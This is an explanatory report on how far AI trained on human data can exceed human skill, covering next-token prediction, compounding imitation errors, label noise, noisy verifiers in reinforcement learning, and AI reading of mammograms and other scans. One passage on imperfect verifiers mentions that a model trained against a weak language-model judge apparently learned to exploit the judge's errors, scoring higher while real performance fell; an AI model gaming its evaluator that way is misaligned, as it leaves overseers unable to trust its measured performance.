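Language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the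 gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with word fragments, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

GPT-2 also beat people in a second prediction test, yet people still wrote more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to estimate how likely each plausible continuation is, while a writer needs only one good one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may also have won because they store more facts than a person can, and that good predictors may still be poor planners.

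A model can have abilities that don't show in its behaviour. If it recognizes that a careless doctor wrote the first half of a medical note, the best prediction for the second half is a careless diagnosis, even if the model could produce a better one. Replies to Yudkowsky's post also object that what training would ideally reward is weak evidence of what a real system learns. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges some evidence for this, since language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Yudkowsky answered that the post was meant only to rebut the idea that imitating human text can never require abilities that humans lack. The post does rebut that idea, but it leaves open how much of the extra ability a real model acquires and how to get the model to use it.

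### How small errors compound

As in StarCraft, small mistakes can carry an imitator into situations that its examples do not cover. The harm depends on whether it can recover. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it always recovers immediately, a task of 100 steps contains one bad step on average, and a task of 10 steps contains 0.1. If it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is bad, the averages are about 37 and 0.5. Making the task ten times longer therefore produces ten times as many bad steps if the imitator can recover, and about seventy times as many if it can't.

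The expected damage from a small error rate ε over a task of T steps ranges from about εT to about εT²/2. This may help explain why imitation worked better in chess, where the networks made only about 38 moves per game, than in StarCraft.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert shows what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those answers as well. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It brings the learner's performance closer to the expert's, but the learner is still trained to copy the expert.

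The quadratic growth can be avoided even without such help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with cross-entropy training the damage grows at most in proportion to the task's length, and need not grow at all if the total reward for the task is capped. Their proof assumes that the learner can represent the teacher's behaviour and applies the same rule at every step, and that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, their imitators did no worse on longer tasks. But people often act differently in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable with such teachers.

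A similar dispute concerns language models, which choose each new word based on the ones they have already produced. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this takes a model increasingly far from the human text it learned from. In the simplest version of his argument, each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, so the chance of n correct tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000.

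Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, consider this too pessimistic. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. Errors on the important tokens also differ between attempts, so voting across several attempts corrects many of them. However, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks with a single correct answer, earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones, and accuracy collapsed faster than the formula predicts beyond a certain length. The results are compatible if the effect depends on the task, since every step matters in a long repetitive calculation, while most words in an essay matter much less.

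### Is human data running out of use?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitation can make systems competent but probably not superhuman in many important fields. They say developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that existing data cannot contain theorems and technologies nobody has found yet. They also say progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures.

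Silver and Sutton's argument also applies to systems that learn from human ratings. If an expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling". But the ceiling is set by what experts can recognize, which may be well above what they can do themselves.

Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained on human data will inherit errors that everyone shares. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by experimenting, so Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from "grounded" rewards, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. Someone who has eaten a cake can also provide a grounded reward by reporting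 how it tasted, but an expert who judges the recipe in advance cannot. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated a hundred million more with a program that checked them, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The point about shared errors is their strongest, because a vote can't correct an error that most voters share. But human data includes measurements as well as opinions, such as the positions of Mars recorded in Brahe's journal. How far a system could get from old texts therefore depends on whether they contain measurements that contradict the beliefs of the time. In discussing Sutton's position, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the hypothetical example of a language model trained on data from 1900, which supposedly could not come up with relativity.

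Patel thinks imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. In a 2025 interview, he suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right that reinforcement learning can then reward. Sutton disagreed. The evidence is mixed. Go and Generals.io programs became superhuman without human examples, but AlphaStar did far better with them, and AlphaProof started from human proofs.

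Most developers now combine the two, which is why one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the limits of pure imitation an "academic" question by 2024. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, instead trains its systems by reinforcement learning with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

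## How much do wrong or disputed labels hold a system back?

How much label errors limit a system depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how many there are. With scattered errors, the system mostly needs more examples, because the errors tend to cancel out, as chess players' random slips do in a vote. But if labellers tend to get the same kind of case wrong, the system learns their mistake, because it learns to predict their labels.

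### Why random errors wash out

Suppose doctors mark scans as showing a tumour or not, and a software fault then flips 20% of their labels at random. If scans of a certain kind show a tumour with probability η, the probability that the label reads "tumour" is:

η̃ = 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η) = 0.2 + 0.6η

This is above 50% exactly when η is. Giving the more probable answer, the best rule for the noisy labels, is therefore also best for the clean ones. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) describe this property, known as immunity, in *Label Noise*. With two possible answers, it holds if the fault flips fewer than half of the labels. With more answers, a system can tolerate more noise. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with unlimited data, certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels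 is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, almost 90% of labels can be wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

Noise still slows learning, because it narrows the right answer's lead. If 90% of such scans show a tumour, clean labels split 90 to 10 in favour of "tumour", and noisy ones split 74 to 26. The lead shrinks from 80 points to 48, which is 0.6 of its original size. In the bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive, the extra error caused by limited data is proportional to 1/(κ√n), where κ is this ratio and n is the number of labels. Making up for a κ of 0.6 therefore takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels.

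Experiments with far worse labels support the theory. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled copies. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one. Only 11 in 101 labels were then right, barely more than the 10 expected by chance, yet a network still recognized 91% of new digits. Networks reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with ten random labels per correct one, and 70% on ImageNet with five.

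Rolnick and colleagues explain that random labels push the network's weights in all directions, so their effects roughly cancel out, while correct labels all push the same way. But learning from such noisy labels takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one (22,000 images in total), and 10,000 with fifty random labels for each correct one (510,000 images). For a training set of a given size, clean labels always gave better results.

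In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test with a constant amount of data. Before training, they changed a fixed share of the MNIST labels to random wrong digits.

| Wrong training labels | Network's errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The network was right almost 92% of the time, although only 20% of its training labels were correct. Guan and colleagues also estimated how many noisy labels equal one clean one, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reveals about the true answer. A correct digit label carries 2.3 nats of information, and one that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

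These experiments are a best case, since the researchers created the errors themselves and had plenty of images. With less data, a network can memorize individual wrong labels instead of learning the general pattern. In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) trained networks on tabular datasets with 40% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on the training examples rose faster than accuracy on held-out ones, and the gap kept growing. Networks that memorized more did worse on new examples. Some of these datasets are tiny (one, of sonar signals, has about 200 examples), so the result fits the view that noise increases the number of examples a system needs. Random noise can therefore hold a system back for as long as examples are scarce.

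### Three readers and their shared mistakes

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to have several people label each example and take the majority answer. Suppose three readers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%

If all three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 85% of the time, and the second and third readers add nothing. Real readers are somewhere in between. The table's second row assumes that the readers give one shared answer in a random half of cases and judge independently in the rest. The third row assumes that each reader is right 95% of the time in the easiest 80% of cases but only 45% of the time in the hardest 20%, which still averages 85%.

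| Readers' errors | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93.9% | 100% |
| Shared in half of the cases | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Concentrated in hard cases | 87.9% | 80% |
| Always the same | 85% | 85% |

The errors in the third row hurt a large panel most, even though they are less correlated than those in the second row (0.31 between any two readers, compared with 0.5). The wrong answer tends to win the vote in hard cases, as with the chess players' shared mistakes, and a larger panel makes that more certain.

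Training on many examples is like polling a very large panel, because the system pools the labels of similar cases. With readers like those in the third row, it would be right 80% of the time. In the second row, the result depends on why the readers agree. If they looked at the same badly printed copies while the system trains on the original scans, the system can't predict their shared errors from the scans, so the errors average out. If something visible in the scans misled them, the system learns to make the same error. Labeling errors therefore limit the system's accuracy when it can predict them from the input and they outnumber the right labels in similar cases.

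Rolnick and colleagues found a version of this threshold on MNIST. They added 20 noisy labels for every correct one and skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy barely fell until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. But their noise depended only on which digit an image showed, while people's mistakes also depend on features of the particular image.

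Zhu and colleagues prove that label errors that depend on the case set a minimum on the extra error a method can guarantee. Let ε be the share of cases in which the labels favour a wrong answer or barely favour the right one, and K the number of classes. No method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error below ε(K − 1)/K, however much data it has. With two classes and an ε of 20%, that minimum is 10%, while training on the labels as if they were correct guarantees an extra error of at most about 20%, given enough data. Clever training methods can therefore do little about shared errors without other information, such as biopsy results.

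### Learning who said what

A majority vote discards the identity of the labellers, which is one source of extra information. Guan and colleagues used it to detect diabetic retinopathy. Their 126,522 training images had been graded on a five-point scale by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. Two doctors gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who graded the same image twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. So some of the disagreement came from each doctor's own inconsistency, and some came from lasting differences between doctors.

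A network that learned the doctors' average opinion gave the wrong grade for 23.83% of the test images. The researchers then trained the network to make separate predictions for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, plus one for all the others combined. Averaging the 31 predictions reduced the error to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.58%. In total, this removed about one error in seven and required no new labels.

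Letting the weights vary from image to image did not improve results further. The method can't correct a mistake that most of the doctors share, since it weights doctors by how well their predicted grades match those of colleagues who graded the same image. The answer key might contain such mistakes too, because it was the consensus of three retina specialists, not a record of what later happened to the patients.

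More detailed labels also helped. In clinics, the main question is whether the disease is at least moderate. A network trained only on that yes-or-no question got it wrong for 11.27% of images, while one trained on all five grades got it wrong for 9.92%.

### Noisy feedback in reinforcement learning

Many recent language models are trained with a form of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker scores several answers to the same problem. The checker's mistakes act as label noise, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about how much these mistakes matter.

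Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a simple threshold. Let J be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, it changes over time at the rate:

ṗ = −c (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here c is a positive constant that reflects the size of the training steps, and σ measures the spread of the scores. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise only slows this. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. For example, a checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so learning succeeds but is slower than with a perfect checker. In tests on Python programming tasks with artificial noise, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

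Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that noise did little harm. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed all the scores for a group of answers. Without noise, the model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890. It fell by less than one point when they reversed up to 20% of the groups, by two points at 30%, and sharply at 40%. With so few problems and training runs, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

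By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that noise did serious harm. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers in that wrong set were in fact correct. Once they removed these, training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave 8.5% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers, and was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format. When half of the answers were wrong, none of the five algorithms tested made up the loss, though some were designed to cope with noise.

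The results differ mainly because the two studies used different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues decided separately each time whether to reverse the scores, so over many rounds the feedback still favoured the right solution to every problem. In Zhu and Kang's data, each mislabelled problem always had the same wrong answer. J is negative for such a problem, even if the checker is reliable on all the others, because the correct answer never scores and the wrong one always does. Zhu and Kang also took the wrong answers from the model they went on to train, so training reinforced mistakes that the model already tended to make.

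Real errors are often of the fixed kind. Zhu and Kang corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples they examined from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version of the data. Models trained on the original labels had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test. Because only the labels changed, this is direct evidence that human labelling errors can hold a strong system back.

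Replacing the checker with another language model can also introduce systematic errors. When Plesner and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when they used real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the judge's ratings kept rising while actual performance fell. The model may have learned to exploit the weaker judge's errors, but each comparison rests on one training run and does not isolate the cause.

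### Is there a general floor under human supervision?

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) argues more broadly that whenever human labels or ratings lose some information about the right answer, any system that learns mainly from them has a permanent minimum of extra error, γ, that more data or computing power cannot remove. Earlier work, such as *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), also treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity.

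The main theorem assumes most of its conclusion. One premise is that the rule that best fits the human labels has more error than the truly best rule, by some amount γ greater than zero. The proof then shows that a perfectly trained system ends up with a rule that best fits the human labels, and so has at least that much extra error. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish when human labels lead to the wrong rule. Labels can lose a good deal of information without doing so. For example, if labels are flipped at random 20% of the time, the best rule stays the same and the minimum extra error is zero.

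Another version of the argument, which compares the information in a label with the information needed for accurate answers, fails on the digits of Guan and colleagues. Labels that are wrong 80% of the time carry only 0.044 of a possible 2.3 nats, so by the paper's formula no system trained on them could be wrong less than 80% of the time. The network was wrong 8.23% of the time because it combined tens of thousands of labels, while the formula counts the information in only one.

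The experiments do not establish a floor either. In one, small models learned from human preferences to predict which of two responses people would like better. With 1,000 training pairs, they were right between 40% and 44% of the time, and adding a second signal from another language model raised this to at most 46.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. With 16,000 pairs, two of the three models trained on human preferences alone were still improving. In another experiment, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% when a check against the correct answer replaced the human-style ratings, but using that check guaranteed a perfect score.

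A narrower version of the claim holds up. If labels systematically favour a wrong answer and the system has no other source of information, more data will not correct the error. Rodriguez Dominguez also acknowledges that outside signals, such as running a program to see if it works, can remove the floor.

Labels can also be correct but too coarse, as when people say which of two answers they prefer but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that a system trained on such choices can settle on a worse option than it would if the data included the strength of each preference. Random disagreement can partly indicate that strength, since people may disagree more often when two answers are close in quality. But to use it, a developer would have to know how disagreement relates to preference strength, which the paper argues is usually impossible to verify.

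### When the input does not settle the answer

Some disagreements involve no mistake. Suppose that 70% of patients whose scans look a certain way have cancer and 30% do not, and that nothing in the scans distinguishes them. Even a perfect reader who always says "cancer" for these scans will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all inputs x, this gives the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error:

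R\* = E[1 − max P(Y = k | x)]

P(Y = k | x) is the probability that the true answer is k, given the input, and the maximum is over all possible answers. Only a more informative input, such as a second scan or a blood test, can reduce R\*. Correcting the labels, however, would remove the floor that Zhu and colleagues derive for misleading labels.

Researchers often estimate irreducible error, the error no system can avoid, by having several people label each item. If seven out of ten readers think a comment expresses joy and three think it expresses surprise, a system that answers "joy" will agree with a randomly chosen reader about 70% of the time, and no other answer would do better. The researchers then average the remaining disagreement, 30% in this case, over many items.

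This estimate is too low when there are few readers. Suppose people split evenly between two emotions when labeling a comment, so the true minority share is 50%. Three readers will all agree a quarter of the time by chance and split two to one the rest of the time, so the minority share averages only 25%, half the true value.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tries to correct for such effects. On GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled by emotion, it attributes at least about 33% of systems' errors to irreducible uncertainty. But the estimate depends heavily on the method. For a model that was wrong 38.2% of the time, one method classed 39% of the errors as irreducible, which left most of them avoidable, while another classed practically all of them as irreducible. The paper recommends choosing the number of readers according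 to the precision needed, and publishing which reader gave which label so others can tell careless labelling from real ambiguity.

A label can also record ambiguity. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* compares "hard" labels, such as "dog", with "soft" ones, such as "most likely a dog, but possibly a wolf". Soft labels carry more information but cost more to collect.

Repeated readings measure how predictable people's answers are. For emotions, that may be all there is to know, but a tumour is either present or absent, whatever readers think. Readers can agree and all be wrong, as backgammon experts were about slotting, or they can disagree about a scan that a better reader could interpret correctly. The retinopathy graders contradicted their own earlier grades 29.3% of the time, perhaps because the images were borderline, the graders were careless, or both. Agreement among readers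 therefore can't show how well a machine could do when checked against biopsies or other outcomes. The error rate of the best existing reader or system against those outcomes is only an upper limit on the error that no system could remove.

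## Has AI that reads medical images stalled at the level of specialists?

Software has helped doctors read mammograms (breast X-rays) since 1998. In 2016, researchers began to report that AI matched specialists on some kinds of image. Ten years later, hospitals still rely on radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, and do not have enough of them. This looks like a long stall at expert level. It can be checked, because a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows whether the AI or the doctor was right.

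### Computer-aided mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed a closer look. Few clinics used CAD until 2002, when the public insurance program Medicare increased its payments for it. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and it eventually cost over $400 million a year.

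Early tests had been fairly encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the software. The 31 cancers were hard to detect; screening had missed them, and they were found before the next screen. With CAD, the radiologists' detection rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women they would have recalled for more tests also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software had put false marks on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer, which the radiologists had to dismiss.

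The benefit of computer-aided detection (CAD) disappeared in everyday practice. Researchers compared 495,818 US mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it, and checked cancer registries for diagnoses in the following year. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were roughly half as high with CAD, although that estimate is very imprecise. Clinics were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so the data cannot prove that it did harm, but they make a large benefit unlikely.

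CAD's skill therefore stalled below expert level. Its wide use hid this for years, because clinics adopted it when insurers paid for it rather than when it had been shown to work.

### Claims of expert level, 2016 to 2020

Later systems used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and three became well known for matching or beating specialists. How much each result proves depends on who supplied the reference answers.

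In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google presented a network that detected diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Ophthalmologists had graded its training images, and the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists counted as the correct answer for each test image. The network's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.99. AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reproduced the panel's opinion very well, but the test could not reveal the panel's mistakes.

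In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford claimed that their program CheXNet outperformed radiologists at finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned from labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. For the test, four radiologists read 420 images, and their readings also served as the reference. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a reader finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. CheXNet scored 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low, which suggests that the radiologists often disagreed about who had pneumonia.

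Matching specialists on one disease also did not mean matching them on chest X-rays in general. In a later Danish study, radiologists outperformed four commercial programs at identifying diseases on chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Louis Plesner talks AI x-ray exam reads vs. radiologists'*.

The mammography system that McKinney and colleagues at Google presented in 2020 faced a harder test. A case counted as cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 27 months of the screen in the American data, or 39 months in the British data. Radiologists could be wrong by this standard, and the system outperformed them. It missed a smaller share of cancers, by 9.4 percentage points in the United States and 2.7 in Britain, and raised fewer false alarms.

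### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* says that Hinton later had to walk back the prediction, which had reduced the profession to image analysis.

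Demand for radiologists has grown faster than their number. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists that put the country's shortage of consultant radiologists at nearly 2,300, or 32% of the number it needs. In 2024, demand for imaging rose by 8% and the workforce by 4.7%. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues work for Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software and so has an interest in the shortage, but the figures come from the College.

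Hinton predicted that AI would read images better than radiologists and that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. The second prediction was wrong. The first came roughly true for a few tasks, such as screening mammograms, but not for the job as a whole. Each system could look for only one disease or a handful. 新智元 reports that Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, needed two to three years per disease to collect and label cases, then train and check a model. At two years each, covering 146 abdominal conditions one at a time would take almost 300 years.

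### How far specialists disagree

When a system is scored against expert opinion, its score depends on how consistent the experts are. Guan and colleagues studied labels from retinopathy graders who often contradicted one another and even their own earlier grades.

In screening mammography, readers make a simpler decision, whether to recall the woman, yet they still often differ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five British screening services, where two people read every mammogram. In one service, where the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, both readers wanted to recall 2.3% of the women, who went straight to a clinic. They disagreed about a further 3.4%, whose images went to a third opinion. So when at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, the other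 disagreed about 60% of the time. The readers agreed on more than 96% of all the women, but only because most mammograms are plainly normal.

Written reports vary too. Mall and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation in which 113 participants judged reports on 117 cases. The participants considered 79.6% of the radiologists' reports clinically acceptable, compared with 65.4% of those by Harrison.Rad 1, an earlier version of the company's model. If they had accepted 80% of a program's reports, the program would be at expert level by this measure, and nobody could easily tell whether the other 20% were mistakes.

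### Mammograms checked against later diagnoses

Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by following 115,973 women for 39 months after a screen in 2015 or 2016, long enough to include the next round of screening. By then, doctors had diagnosed 2,001 cancers. The original screen caught 876, another 336 appeared between screens (interval cancers), and the next screen caught 789.

A newer version of Google's system flagged 54.1% of all these cancers on the original mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. The AI also detected more cancers than the readers did in their joint decision after a third opinion.

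The AI recalled more women than the first reader did, 6.5% compared with 5.5%, and any reader can find more cancers by recalling more women. It recalled about 10 more women per 1,000, and 1.8 of those had a cancer that was found within the 39 months. That is 18%, compared with about 14% of the women the first reader recalled. The AI therefore seems to have found more cancers because it was better at identifying cancer, and not just because it had a lower threshold for recall.

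The size of the advantage is less certain. The AI flagged about a quarter of the interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases, but the exact spot where the tumour later appeared in only 58%. If doctors had recalled the other 42% of these women, they might have looked in the wrong place and found nothing.

Whether the AI outperforms human readers also depends on which cancers are counted. If only those that readers caught at the original screening are counted, the AI detects 91.3% of them. It could at best tie, because the readers caught all of them by definition. If the cancers that readers missed are also counted, the same system is ahead on the same images.

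An update to Transpara, a commercial product, shows a similar split. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Each version gives an examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the table shows how often the score was 10.

| Group of examinations | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
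|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women whom radiologists recalled but who had no cancer (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The product's overall AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, but almost all of the improvement was on cancers that radiologists had already found. There was no improvement on the cancers they had missed, and the new version was more likely to share their false alarms. A system would come to resemble radiologists in this way if most of its training labels came from cancers they had spotted, though Larsen and colleagues did not test that.

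Some interval cancers are simply not visible at screening, which would also hold the figure down. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two versions flagged different cancers: 66 interval cancers scored 10 with both, 24 only with the old version and 23 only with the new one. Between them they flagged 113 of the 200, so neither had reached the limit of what the images contain. (Using both would also produce more false alarms.)

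### The Swedish trial

The studies above used old mammograms, and nobody acted on the AI's answers. CAD showed that such tests can mislead. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarizes a review in which AI beat radiologists in laboratory reading tests (AUC 0.87 versus 0.81) but did only as well as radiologists had in actual screening.

The best evidence from practice is MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's national screening programme. It assigned 105,915 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, in both cases with the software's findings as an aid.

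*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% fewer readings. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The rest were interval cancers, which became apparent only after screening had cleared the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due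 to chance.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% slightly overstates the improvement. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the published rates imply that it prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have gone undetected at least until the next screen, about two years later, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra tumours were small but invasive.

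MASAI also doesn't measure how good the AI is on its own, since a radiologist read every mammogram and made every decision. Part of the gain may have come from the AI's marks, and part from having two radiologists concentrate on the riskiest tenth or so of the images. A system well below expert level could in principle improve results if it detected different things from the radiologists using it.

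Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to separating the two. Two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms. *Ten Years* reports that AI plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04. So by 2023, AI alone detected breast cancer about as well as two radiologists, a higher standard than one.

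Researchers in other countries report similar gains when radiologists work with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after the screening programme introduced AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was randomized, so other differences may have contributed.

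Doctors who work with AI may become less skilled over time. The Decoder describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. If the same happens in radiology, AI could pass expert level partly because experts get worse.

### Models that read every kind of scan

Screening mammography is one narrow task, but radiologists also have to interpret unfamiliar scans of any part of the body without being told which disease to look for. General-purpose AI models can attempt this, and the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested them since September 2025 with Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE). On the 50 difficult cases in the first version, board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

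Two months later the lab tested Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, report a score of 51% through the public website and an average of 57% over three runs through the programming interface, in which the model solved 26 to 30 of the 50 cases. A score of 51% is only three cases better than the trainees, so the higher average is more convincing. Gemini correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis in which GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and had diagnosed a different bowel disorder.

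RadLE 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and a different scoring system. Readers also rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. But Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists in raw accuracy.

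A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose two readers can each diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly. A right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who answers every case with full confidence scores 60 − 40 = 20. One who says "I don't know" in 30 of the 40 cases they would have got wrong scores 60 − 10 = 50. The second reader is no better at diagnosis but much safer to work with. The remaining gap on RadLE 2.0 is largely of this kind, since many models answered nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

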